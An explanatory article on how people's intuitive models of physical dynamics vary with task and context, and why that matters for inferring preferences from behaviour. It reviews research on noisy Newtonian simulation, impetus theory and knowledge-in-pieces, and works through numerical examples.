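# How people's intuitive models of physical and causal dynamics change with task and context

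## What is an intuitive model of dynamics, and why does reward inference need one?

An intuitive model of dynamics is the set of beliefs a person uses to predict how objects and other causal systems will behave, such as where a thrown ball will land or how long a piece of work will take. Psychologists study the physical side under the name intuitive physics. People's predictions are quick and often accurate, but sometimes badly wrong. Researchers still dispute whether people make them by running a rough simulation of the scene or by applying shortcuts and half-remembered rules.

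The same person can give different answers to the same physical problem depending on the task. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul gave the same undergraduates two tasks about a ball swinging on a cord that is cut at some point in the swing. On a screen, the students slid a bucket to catch the falling ball, and on paper, they drew its path. Most slid the bucket roughly to where Newton's laws would send the ball, allowing for some uncertainty about what they saw, but most drew paths that do not fit those laws.

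The *dynamics* of a situation are the rules by which it changes over time and in response to actions. A person's *internal model* is their beliefs about the dynamics, true or false, which they use to predict and plan. Even a crude rule like "things fall straight down" counts as an internal model because it yields a prediction; the person need not simulate the fall in their head. *Context* is everything about a task that can vary while its true dynamics stay the same, including the wording, the display, the response it requires, the goal, and the problems that came just before. Whether the student holds a mouse or a pencil is part of the context, because the ball falls the same way in both cases.

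### What an action says about a goal

Reward inference means using a person's behaviour to estimate what they want. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward (a number for how good an outcome is) and looks for the behaviour that earns it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery.

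We can infer what a person wanted from their actions only if we also know or assume what they thought those actions would do. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student knew how long the paper would take has to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. The sensible reading is that the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged how long the writing would take. Both readings fit the behaviour, but they differ on what the student believed, which nobody can observe.

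*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a simple example in which a person's choice depends on how they believe the environment works, even though their goal stays the same. The person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. If they believe the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, they prefer the robot to go left. If they believe the left edge is a dead end, they prefer it to go right.

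### The choice rule

To work backwards from actions, an observer needs a rule that says how wants and beliefs produce actions. The usual one makes the probability of an action rise exponentially with the reward the person expects from it:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\alpha\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, V(s')\,\big]$$

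Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ is an action, and $a'$ ranges over all available actions. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person expects if they take action $a$ now. The internal model $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability they give to state $s'$ coming next if they do $a$ in $s$; the hat distinguishes it from the true dynamics $T$. $R$ is the reward for that step. $V(s')$ is the reward they expect from $s'$ onwards. They also use $\hat T$ to work this out, so a false belief about one step affects the value of every plan that includes that step. The formula is $V(s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_{a}\exp(\alpha Q(s,a))$, a smoothed version of the highest available $Q$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The parameter $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person takes the better action. When it is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost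 always choose the best action.

Economists and computer scientists arrive at the same formula but interpret its randomness differently. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always take their best action, and it looks random because the observer cannot see everything that matters to them. The computer scientists' version assumes that people actually randomize their actions.

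The choice of $\hat T$ matters more. Earlier work in inverse reinforcement learning mostly used the true dynamics. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used the person's own beliefs about the dynamics, which can be wrong, on the idea that an action that looks foolish in the real world may be close to the best one under those beliefs. This method attributes every systematic mistake to false beliefs, so it would infer a false internal model for someone who has accurate beliefs but plans badly. Reddy and colleagues allow for a similar case, in which a person knows the real dynamics but plans with a simpler model because it takes less effort. $\hat T$ then stands for the model the person plans with, and how much effort they spend may well depend on the task.

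In a numerical example of the reversal on the grid, the robot starts on the second of seven squares in a row and the treasure is on the seventh. The treasure is worth 10, each step subtracts 1, there is no discounting, and $\alpha = 1$. The person steering expects to take the best route after the first move. If they believe the row wraps round, starting left takes two steps (worth 8) and starting right takes four (worth 6). If they believe the left edge is a dead end, starting left takes seven steps (worth 3) and starting right takes five (worth 5). The gap is 2 in both cases, so they start left 88 percent of the time if they believe the row wraps and 12 percent of the time if they believe it doesn't. An observer who knows that the row does not wrap, and assumes the person knows this too, can explain an 88 percent rate of starting left only by wrongly inferring that the person wants something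 there. A one-off bonus of 4 on the leftmost square would predict exactly that rate.

Stated preferences work in much the same way, which matters because developers use them to train AI systems. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) describe a person comparing a car's short drive along a cliff edge with a long detour inland. The short drive is better only if the car can be trusted to stay on the road. Their rule has the same exponential form and values each path by how the person thinks the car will drive. When they primed people's beliefs about the car's ability, the stated preferences shifted. Those beliefs are about a driver's skill rather than a law of motion, but they enter the calculation at the same point, as an expectation about what happens next.

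### Sharing beliefs between tasks

So the observer sees choices and must explain them with two unknowns, $R$ and $\hat T$. Rawat and Rust count that, with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the choices supply $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, while the beliefs alone contain $|S|^2|A|$. For seven squares and two moves, that is 7 against 98, or against 84 once probabilities are required to sum to one. More footage of the same task does not help, since it only pins down the same 7 numbers more precisely. Shah and colleagues cite a more sweeping result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, that if the observer places no limits on how a person might turn wants into actions, any reward fits any behaviour, because the person could be someone who would act in just this way no matter what they wanted.

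The observer therefore has to assume something about either the person's beliefs or their goal. Economists commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true dynamics. The observer can then measure the dynamics directly and solve for the reward, but this method cannot account for the student with the late paper. Alternatively, the observer can study a task where the goal is plain and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust use the example of professional tennis. It is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so where they aim reveals what they believe about each kind of serve. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) does something similar with foraging, recovering an agent's internal model, including its false beliefs, from how the agent collects rewards.

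Knowing what someone believes about tennis serves is of little use for reward inference if that knowledge applies only to tennis. Two further ideas are meant to extend it to other settings.

The *belief-sharing assumption* is that a person uses the same internal model in several tasks. Under this assumption, the person's choices in each task $i = 1, \dots, n$ follow the choice rule with that task's reward $R_i$ and the same beliefs, so $\hat T_1 = \hat T_2 = \dots = \hat T_n$.

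*Calibration transfer* uses this assumption. The observer first watches the person in tasks where the goal is known, holds $R$ fixed, and finds the $\hat T$ that makes the observed actions most probable. The observer then watches the same person in a task where the goal is unknown, holds $\hat T$ fixed at that estimate, and finds the most probable $R$. This requires less than full belief-sharing, because the beliefs in the calibration tasks have to match those in the new task only on points that affect the choice there. However, the procedure does not check that they match.

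Assuming that a person uses the same internal model in every task makes that model easier to infer. In the toy example, if the person brings a new model to each task, every new task adds 7 numbers of evidence and 84 unknowns. If the model is shared, a new task with a known goal adds the 7 numbers and no unknowns. A task with an unknown goal doesn't narrow the gap, because it adds about as many unknown rewards as numbers of evidence. Even with known goals, it would take twelve tasks for the evidence to match the unknowns, so in practice researchers also describe beliefs with a handful of parameters. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven in their continuous tasks. They also point out that an internal model in which every action leads straight to the goal can explain the behaviour in a single task. Tasks with different goals rule out that explanation, provided the beliefs are shared.

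Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that all tasks share one internal model, which stays fixed over time. They defend treating the model as fixed when people have practised with a system and still find it awkward. Shah and colleagues come closest to stating these ideas formally, though for a person's whole way of planning and not just their beliefs about dynamics. They assume that the person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, and that the observer knows the reward in some of them. They call the first assumption strong because people probably have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. Whether it holds depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar", which they don't specify.

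The pendulum studies suggest that a model measured in one task may not apply in another. Reddy and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Alfonso Caramazza, Michael McCloskey and Bert Green to show that people's internal models differ from reality. Smith and colleagues repeated that study's drawing task, and the errors people made on paper did not carry over to the bucket task. This doesn't undermine Reddy and colleagues' own estimates, because they measure beliefs from steering and apply them to steering. But an observer who calibrated on people's drawings and then used the result to interpret their catches would misinterpret them.

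### Laws, quantities and read-out

When one person behaves as if they held two different beliefs, the difference can lie in the laws they apply, in the quantities they plug into those laws, or in the way they read out an answer. The pendulum separates these fairly cleanly. Once the cord is cut, Newton's laws give the ball's position after time $t$ as

$$x = x_0 + v_x t, \qquad y = y_0 + v_y t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

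The law is the form of the equations, with steady motion sideways and accelerating motion down. The starting position, the starting velocity and the strength of gravity $g$ are quantities that a person has to find out, usually by looking. In other problems, the quantities include mass and friction. Reddy and colleagues studied players of a moon-landing game who steered as though gravity were weaker than it was. These players seem to have had a usable law but the wrong value for $g$.

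Someone who misjudges a quantity can make the same prediction as someone who has the wrong law. Suppose the cord is cut at the bottom of the swing, when the ball is 1.25 metres above the floor and moving sideways at 1 metre per second. With $g$ rounded to 10 m/s², the ball falls for half a second and lands half a metre to the side. One person thinks that released objects drop straight down. Another applies Newton's laws correctly but has seen only a still picture and assumes the ball is at rest. Both predict that the ball will land directly below the point of release, so that answer alone doesn't show which error a person made. Showing them the swing might, because it gives the second person the missing speed but doesn't change the first person's law. When Smith and colleagues let people watch the pendulum move before they drew, the drawings changed in ways that fitted a new estimate of the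 ball's speed, with no sign of better laws.

Read-out is the step from a prediction to a response. To catch the ball, a person needs to predict only where it will land. To release it into a fixed bucket, they have to work backwards to the right moment and then click on time. To draw the path, they need to predict many points in a row. The same prediction can therefore produce different errors in different tasks, which is why Smith and colleagues' model uses one component to predict where the ball goes in both catching and releasing, and a separate component in each task to turn that prediction into a response. They also consider whether the odd drawings could be noisy read-outs of an accurate model of physics, but they think a second system of knowledge is more likely, partly because people make similar errors when they describe such motion in words without drawing.

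A reward learner (the person or program doing the inference) has to handle these differences in different ways. Laws and quantities are both part of $\hat T$. If a change of context alters only the quantities, the learner can keep the form of the internal model and re-estimate a few numbers, such as the speed a player thinks the lander has. If it alters the laws, the old estimate may be of little use, and the learner has to recalibrate in the new context. Read-out is outside $\hat T$, between what the person expects and what the observer records. The choice rule can barely account for it, because $\alpha$ can represent unreliable actions but not consistently late ones. A learner that ignores read-out will attribute the lateness to the person's beliefs or desires.

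## Can one noisy Newtonian model explain people's physical judgments?

According to the noisy Newton account, people apply roughly correct physical laws to uncertain perceptions, and many of their mistakes come from misjudging the scene. If that is right, a change of context mostly alters the quantities people put into the laws rather than the laws themselves, which is easier for a reward learner to handle than a change in the laws.

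### From a glance to a prediction

Suppose someone looks at a stack of ten blocks and has to say how many will fall. They see the blocks with some error, so the true stack could be any of several that would have looked much the same. They weigh these possibilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

Here $o$ is what they saw and $s$ is a possible true scene. $P(s)$, the prior, is how common they take such scenes to be, and $P(o \mid s)$ is how likely scene $s$ is to look like $o$. They then draw a few possible scenes $s_1, \dots, s_N$ from this distribution, apply the laws of motion to each, and average the outcomes:

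$$\text{prediction} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(s_i)$$

where $f(s_i)$ is the number of blocks that fall in scene $s_i$. If they imagine five slightly different stacks, in which 0, 6, 6, 8 and 10 blocks fall, their answer is 6. They may give that answer about a stack that in fact stands, without having made any mistake about the laws.

Someone who watches two balls collide can use the same reasoning to work backwards from the speeds they saw to the masses that would have produced them. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013) tested the account on judgments of this kind in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*.

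### Which ball is heavier?

When ball $a$ runs head-on into ball $b$, conservation of momentum fixes the ratio of their masses. With $u$ for velocities before the collision and $v$ for velocities after it,

$$\frac{m_a}{m_b} = \frac{v_b - u_b}{u_a - v_a}$$

This formula does not include the balls' bounciness, so anyone who saw all the velocities exactly and applied it would judge which ball is heavier equally well whether the balls bounced a lot or a little. But experiments by Todd and Warren in 1982 showed that people are less accurate when the balls bounce less. People also tend to think that the ball that was moving at the start is heavier, even when it is lighter.

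Gilden and Proffitt concluded in 1989 that judging which of two colliding balls is heavier is too complicated for people, who rely on two rules instead. One is that the ball that leaves the collision faster is lighter, and the other is that a ball that bounces back is lighter than one that doesn't. People follow whichever rule stands out. If both do, they use the one they prefer, and if neither does, they guess.

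Sanborn and colleagues argue that people would make the same errors if they applied the correct laws to speeds they perceived imprecisely. Suppose a ball moving at speed 2 hits a resting ball, and afterward the first ball moves at 0.5 and the second at 1.5. The ratio of the first ball's mass to the second's is 1.5/(2 − 0.5) = 1, so the balls weigh the same. Someone who sees the initial speed as 1.8 and the other speeds correctly gets 1.5/(1.8 − 0.5), or about 1.15, and concludes that the first ball is about 15 percent heavier.

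Random errors like this don't produce a consistent bias, because the same person will sometimes see the first speed as 2.2 and get a mass ratio of 1.5/1.7, or about 0.88. The bias comes from the prior. In the model, people expect velocities near zero to be the most common, so they adjust what they see towards zero. If they shrank every velocity by the same proportion, the mass ratio would stay at 1. But they shrink the starting velocities more, because Newton's laws allow the final velocities to vary so much that people have only weak expectations about them and rely more on what they saw. For example, a very heavy ball arriving at speed 2 can leave a light one moving at 4 while still moving at 2 itself, so the final velocities add up to 6. A very light ball that hits a heavy one at the same speed bounces straight back, and the final velocities add up to −2.

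Some made-up numbers show the effect. The moving ball seems heavier whenever the final velocities seem to add up to more than the starting ones. In the example, both sums are 2. If expectations and perceptual errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a sum is the observed value times $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, where $\tau$ is the spread of the expectations and $\sigma$ the spread of the errors. If $\sigma$ is 1, and $\tau$ is 3 for the starting sum and 5 for the final sum, the estimates are 1.8 for the starting sum and 1.92 for the final sum. The moving ball therefore seems heavier on average, however many collisions the person watches.

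When Sanborn and colleagues repeated the 1982 experiments, they found a bias of this kind, and it grew as the balls became less bouncy. In perfectly bouncy collisions, people judged the masses equal when the moving ball had 0.91 times the mass of the other, which is not reliably different from 1. The figure fell to 0.59 when the balls separated at half their approach speed, as in the example, and to 0.27 when they separated at a tenth of their approach speed.

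Gilden and Proffitt's rules also judge the moving ball in the example to be heavier, because the resting ball leaves the collision faster. Sanborn and colleagues compared the two explanations by scoring both on all the judgments, with a penalty for extra parameters, so that lower scores are better. For collisions in which both balls were moving, noisy Newton scored 1,398 and the rules 1,437. For collisions with a resting ball, noisy Newton scored 2,011 and the rules 2,522. The rules did badly on the least striking collisions, where people's choices still followed the true masses to some extent, which the rules cannot reproduce.

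Noisy Newton also fits two earlier findings that a fixed pair of rules has trouble explaining. The bias gets stronger when an experimenter hides the balls' approach, which would make sense if people then have to rely on their prior. It also shrinks with training, where people may be replacing their general expectations with the speeds in the experiment.

Sanborn and colleagues then applied the model to judgments of whether one block made another move or the second block set off by itself. Thirty people each judged 300 clips that varied in the blocks' speeds, the gap between them and the delay before the second one moved. The psychologist Albert Michotte had noticed that people have a stronger impression of causation when the struck object leaves more slowly than the first one arrived. This seems paradoxical, because a faster departure would be a larger effect. Newton's laws resolve the paradox.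 If the masses are equal, a resting object cannot leave faster than the first one arrived, so a fast departure looks less like a real collision.

The model agreed with 73 percent of these causality judgments. Predicting each answer from the average response to similar clips did equally well. Sanborn and colleagues kept the parameters that describe how people see speeds unchanged from the mass task, but they fitted three new parameters to the causality judgments. Their claim that one consistent set of parameters fits several kinds of judgment is therefore fair only for the speed parameters.

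In all these cases, a change of context alters people's answers while the laws they believe in stay the same. Hiding the approach removes information, training changes the prior, and instructions can matter too. When Sanborn and colleagues stopped telling people that the blocks had equal mass and said that no real collision was involved, impressions of causation became weaker. Dropping the equal-mass assumption from the model had a similar effect. A reward learner that ignores these effects can infer the wrong preferences even when the person believes the right physical laws. For example, someone who wants the heavier of two balls, and keeps choosing the one that was moving because it seems heavier to them, would seem to the learner to prefer moving balls.

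### Falling towers

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, extended the idea from two balls on a line to scenes with many objects. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", a mental counterpart of the software that moves objects in video games in small time steps. Their model runs an ordinary physics engine many times on slightly different versions of a scene. It has three adjustable numbers: how uncertain the viewer is about where the blocks are, how strong a stray push the viewer allows for, and how much heavier the viewer thinks the heavy blocks are.

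In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall, judging each tower six times. The model fitted best with a position error of a fifth of a block's shorter side and pushes about as strong as a light tap. Its predictions then correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.64 for exact physics with no uncertainty. One tower stood, though delicately balanced, but people rated it among the least stable. The model makes the same mistake because nearly every slightly different version of that tower falls.

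Battaglia and colleagues then kept the position error fixed and changed only what each new task required. The table shows how well people's average judgments correlate with the full model and with a version that lacks one component.

| Question | Full model | Reduced model | Missing ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | uncertainty |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 | uncertainty |
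| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 | differences in mass |
| Which way, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.78 | 0.41 | differences in mass |
| Which colour of block falls off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | obstacles on the table |
| The same, with the direction of the bump shown | 0.86 | 0.64 | obstacles on the table |

The heavy blocks were ten times as heavy as the light ones, and the model fitted best when it assumed a factor of eight. For the bumped table, Battaglia and colleagues raised the strength of the push to match the bumps that people had seen in practice trials. Predicting people's answers without physics, from features such as the tower's height, did worse in every experiment. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that each judgment uses only three to seven simulations, based on how much people's answers varied when they saw the same tower again.

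This is good evidence for the belief-sharing assumption, at least among similar tasks, because a number estimated from one question helped predict the answers to others. The evidence is limited for reward inference, though, because the correlations are with averages over groups of about ten people. A reward learner usually needs one person's beliefs, and differences between individuals may cancel out in a group average.

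### Where does the uncertainty come from?

The gap between 0.92 and 0.64 shows that uncertainty matters, but not what people are uncertain about. Battaglia and colleagues found that uncertainty about positions and uncertainty about pushes had similar effects on the model's predictions. In *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, a group at Tsinghua University instead puts the uncertainty in the physical law itself, proposing that people represent gravity as a spread of directions centred on straight down.

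People watched stacks of blocks collapse under tilted gravity and judged whether the fall looked normal. They still accepted about half of the falls when gravity was about 20 degrees off vertical. That much uncertainty about the direction of gravity would also explain why tall stacks look less stable than short ones, since a small tilt is enough to topple a tall stack.

The journal eLife published the work with three reviews, all of which questioned where the noise came from. One reviewer pointed out that a little added noise will often improve a model's fit to human judgments. A model without noise assumes perfect information about the scene, which no person has. So a noisy model of gravity will probably fit people's judgments better than an exact one, even if people think gravity points straight down and are unsure only about the blocks.

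A different reviewer argued that most people would correctly say a single block on a level table stays put, however tall it is. But tilting gravity by 20 degrees would tip over any block more than about 2.7 times as tall as it is wide, if it didn't slide first. The researchers reply that people do feel that a needle standing on its end might fall, and that any model with noise predicts the same. They also concede that their model is mathematically equivalent to one with fixed gravity and noise from other sources.

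Their best evidence for putting the noise in gravity comes from turning the scene upside down. They reasoned that the unfamiliar view should make perception less certain, but the spread did not widen, and each person's spread was closely correlated across the two orientations (0.91). This shows that the spread is stable in each person, but it is weaker evidence about where the spread comes from, since turning a picture over need not make the blocks' positions harder to see. A better test, which they credit to a reviewer, is to put a wall on one side of the stack. The wall should make people's judgments lopsided if they are imagining gusts and knocks, but it should make no difference if the spread belongs to their idea of gravity.

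It would help a reward learner to know whether a person's uncertainty comes from an imprecise idea of gravity or from a poor view of the blocks. The person brings the same imprecise idea to every task, whereas uncertainty caused by a poor view goes away when the view improves.

### Conjunction errors and partial simulation

If people judge probabilities by counting simulated outcomes, they should never judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Suppose someone runs ten simulations, and a falling sphere lands on the grass in four of them. A cannonball can hit the sphere in at most four of the simulations where the sphere lands on the grass. Adding noise to the simulations doesn't change this limit.

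People still make the mistake of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) showed 60 people short clips in which a cannonball flew towards a sphere falling over a hole in a lawn. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. On average, people put the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass at 37 percent. When they saw the same scenes again, they put the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass at 45 percent. On average across the scenes, 72 percent of people rated the combination as more likely.

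Ludwin-Peery and colleagues tested whether people were misreading the question, for example as "if the cannonball hits the sphere, how likely is the grass?" They tried three wordings on 180 more people, including one that asked how likely it was that "both will happen", and the error stayed at about 7 percentage points in all three. In new scenes shown to 100 further people, the error was 10 points for two balls flying out of tubes, 4 for a ball that might bounce off a board into a tube, and 5 for a still picture of a tower containing a block of unknown weight.

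Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept these results and offer an explanation that keeps simulation. They suggest that people move forward in time only the objects that seem relevant to the question. A question about the cannonball makes people simulate the cannonball. A question about the sphere and the grass doesn't mention it, so people sometimes leave it out. Let $H$ be a hit, $G$ the sphere landing on the grass, and $p(S)$ the probability that someone simulates the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it. Then

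$$p(G) = p(S)\,\big[\,p(H)\,p(G \mid H) + (1 - p(H))\,p(G \mid \neg H)\,\big] + (1 - p(S))\,p(G \mid \neg H)$$

$$p(H \wedge G) = p(H)\,p(G \mid H)$$

Suppose the sphere is right over the hole. The cannonball hits it with probability 0.8, and the sphere lands on the grass with probability 0.6 after a hit and 0.05 otherwise. The probability of both a hit and a landing on the grass is then 0.48. Someone who always simulates the cannonball gives the grass alone a probability of 0.49, which is consistent because it is higher than 0.48. If the probability of simulating the cannonball, $p(S)$, is 0.87, the average answer for the grass alone drops to about 0.43, so people wrongly rate the combination as more likely than the grass alone.

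Bass and colleagues tested this on 60 people with 15 scenes, asking separately for each probability in the equations. Their best fit was 0.87, and with that one number, the model's predictions of the size of the error correlated at 0.91 with people's answers across scenes. By the equations, the error should also vanish when the sphere would land on the grass anyway, because leaving out the cannonball then makes little difference. People rated the combination 6 points less likely than the grass alone over all 15 scenes, as logic requires, but 9 points more likely in the four scenes most like the original ones.

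This reply is strong for the cannonball, although at two of the five starting positions people made the error where the model predicts little or none. It is also narrow, because Bass and colleagues tested only this type of scene, and a still picture of a tower has no obvious moving object for people to leave out. They also had too little data on each person to tell whether 13 percent of people always ignore the cannonball or everyone ignores it 13 percent of the time.

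If they are right, a reward learner also has to track which objects are in a person's internal model. That set would depend on what the question mentions, even when the person has the right physical laws and accurate estimates of speed and mass.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues describe two more failures in *Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning* (2019) and a longer paper, *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (2021). People watching about ten objects often don't notice when one or two appear or vanish. Partial simulation might also explain this, if people represent only a few objects at a time. But people sometimes predict physical events in the wrong order, which is harder to explain if they simulate the scene step by step, even with some objects missing.

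### Which problems does the account cover?

Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, argue that simulation is both "too weak" and "too strong" as a theory of how people reason about the physical world.

The model is too weak because people easily answer questions that a simulation could hardly begin to answer. If an airline loses a locked suitcase and finds it three days later in another city, still locked, the owner can be sure that the shirt they packed is inside. Nobody can simulate those three days, because nobody knows what happened. A simple rule, that things in a closed container stay there, gives the answer at once. Battaglia and colleagues also accept that people use shortcuts when simulation would take too much time and precision, and Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract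 reasoning explains people's reaction time*, combine simulation and such shortcuts in one model.

A single noisy Newtonian model is too strong because it predicts that people will do well on problems where they do badly. People make systematic errors about balance beams, which obey the same laws as block towers. A balance beam is a kind of tower, and Davis and colleagues point out that the procedure that generated the towers for the 2013 experiments would occasionally build one. Marcus and Davis had earlier found that imperfect perception, as Battaglia and colleagues model it, could not account for these errors. People also do badly when they draw the path of a ball cut from a pendulum, although they are good at catching it.

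Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, who support the account, note in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that most of the famous errors come from abstract diagrams or requests for explanations. They suggest that people handle these with a separate system for reasoning about rules. (Other psychologists attribute the errors to impetus theory, the false belief that a moving object carries an internal push that keeps it on its path and then fades.) Sanborn and colleagues, also supporters, suggest that people's Newtonian knowledge may be local, meaning that it is accurate for the kinds of things they are used to seeing but unavailable when the same problem is described differently. They show that this knowledge need not involve equations, since comparing a new collision with 50 imperfect memories of old ones gives nearly the same judgments as the full model. They acknowledge that people's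 ideas about force don't seem to fit, because people tend to think that one colliding object pushes and the other resists, whereas under Newton's third law both push equally.

These replies defend the account but narrow its scope. Davis and colleagues object that the theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone can say in advance which problems people will treat in a Newtonian way. That seems too harsh for the tower experiments, where the model did predict answers to new questions. But the objection does apply to calibration transfer, where the observer needs to know beforehand whether people will treat a new task in a Newtonian way. And if people do have a separate system for diagrams and explanations, then a single person has at least two internal models of the same falling ball, and the belief-sharing assumption fails between them even if noisy Newton is exactly right about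 one.

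## Do people hold a stable false theory of motion or assemble answers from fragments?

Supporters of the noisy Newton account attribute most of the famous errors to a separate way of reasoning about diagrams and explanations. Psychologists have argued since the early 1980s about what that reasoning consists of. Some think people hold a false theory of motion and apply it to many problems, while others think people have many small ideas and build each answer from whichever ones the problem brings to mind.

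A false theory is no great obstacle to reward inference as long as it is stable. Suppose someone believes that a push wears off by itself at a rate $k$, even without friction. They expect a puck launched at speed $v_0$ to slow to $v_0 e^{-kt}$ after time $t$, and to stop at a distance of

$$d = \int_0^\infty v_0 e^{-kt}\,dt = \frac{v_0}{k}$$

If someone launches a puck at 2 metres per second along a frictionless track and wants it to stop 4 metres away, then $k$, the rate at which they expect the push to wear off, is 0.5 per second. An observer who has measured this can work out that a later launch at 3 metres per second was meant to stop at 6 metres, even though the real puck keeps sliding. An observer who assumed the person understood frictionless motion would conclude that they didn't want the puck to stop. But the measurement helps with a later task only if the person expects the push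 to wear off there too. If pucks bring that idea to mind and spacecraft don't, knowing $k$ won't help the observer interpret how the person steers a spacecraft.

### The impetus theory

The best-known candidate for a stable false theory is the impetus theory, the belief that a fading internal push keeps an object moving. The psychologist Michael McCloskey proposed that people hold this theory. In Newton's physics, an object needs no push to keep moving in a straight line at a steady speed, and it slows only if a force such as friction acts on it.

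Much of the evidence comes from simple drawings. In 1980, McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked people to predict the path of a ball shot through a coiled tube lying flat on a table. The ball leaves the tube in a straight line, but 51 percent predicted that it would keep curving, as if the tube had given it a curved impetus. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, describe this result and a later one in which 25 percent of people pushed a real puck through a curved tube in a way that suggested the same belief.

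Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, who introduced the pendulum drawings in a 1981 study, also attributed the errors to a naive theory. Physics courses reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. When Cooke and Breedin gave people three versions of the pendulum problem, those without a college physics course drew 11 of 45 paths correctly, and those with one drew 28 of 45.

In 1983, McCloskey, Washburn and Felch described the *straight-down belief*, the belief that an object released by a moving carrier falls vertically. The object actually keeps the carrier's forward speed and lands further on. Vicovaro (2023) reviews their three tests in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*. About half of the people tested on paper made the error. When people had to hit a target on the floor with a ball while walking, about half let go directly above it. About half of those who watched videos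 and animations of such a fall reported that the object dropped vertically.

These errors could still be separate mistakes. The most direct evidence that they come from one theory is a set of interviews in which McCloskey had 13 people think aloud about motion problems and then questioned them at length. He concluded that 11 of them held the impetus theory. The sample was small, and Cooke and Breedin point out that an interviewer's questions can lead people towards an answer.

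Evidence from children also gives some support to the view that people hold a stable false theory. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the curved-tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. The youngest children did as well as the students, and school-aged children made more errors than either group. Kaiser and colleagues take this to mean that school-aged children are forming theories that contain false principles. But the children could also have picked up one mistaken idea about curves without forming a wider theory.

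A second developmental study shows why consistency is hard to judge. Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985), in *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, asked children where a ball would land if it rolled off a table and if a moving toy train dropped it. The youngest expected it to fall straight down in both cases. Older children were more aware that the ball from the table would keep moving forward, but they were no better with the train. The two falls are alike under Newton's laws, so the older children's answers look inconsistent. But their answers may be consistent under the impetus theory, because a rolling ball has its own impetus and a carried ball may have none. A fair test of whether someone applies a false theory consistently has to use problems that are alike under that theory.

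### Knowledge in pieces

The main rival to the impetus theory is Andrea diSessa's "knowledge in pieces". On this view, intuitive physics consists largely of hundreds or thousands of small expectations that people abstract from everyday experience. diSessa calls them phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. He calls them primitive because people feel no need to explain them further.

Sherin (2006), in *Common Sense Clarified*, gives several examples of primitives. One is that more resistance calls for more effort. People rely on it when they say, as they sometimes do, that a vacuum cleaner has to work harder when a hand covers the nozzle and the pitch of the motor rises. Another is that a push moves an object in the direction of the push, which is right for a parked pram but wrong for something already moving sideways. A third is that things die away, which people apply to both a sliding book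 and a ringing bell. A fourth is that a groove guides a ball without exerting any force on it.

The scene a person sees determines which primitive comes to mind. diSessa distinguishes how likely a primitive is to become active in a given scene from how likely it is to stay active as the person keeps thinking. A small change to a diagram, or a longer look at the same one, can therefore change the person's answer.

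diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, describe the impetus theory as about half a dozen primitives that tend to come together in one class of problems. The two views therefore predict many of the same errors. They disagree about whether one person's errors on different problems should go together.

Leiser (2001) argues in *Scattered naive theories* that nothing in long-term memory makes inconsistent beliefs consistent, which is a general reason to expect that people don't hold a single coherent theory of motion. People reconcile two beliefs only when they hold both in working memory, which has room for very little. Someone could keep two conflicting ideas about motion indefinitely if no problem ever brought both to mind.

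### Do one person's errors go together?

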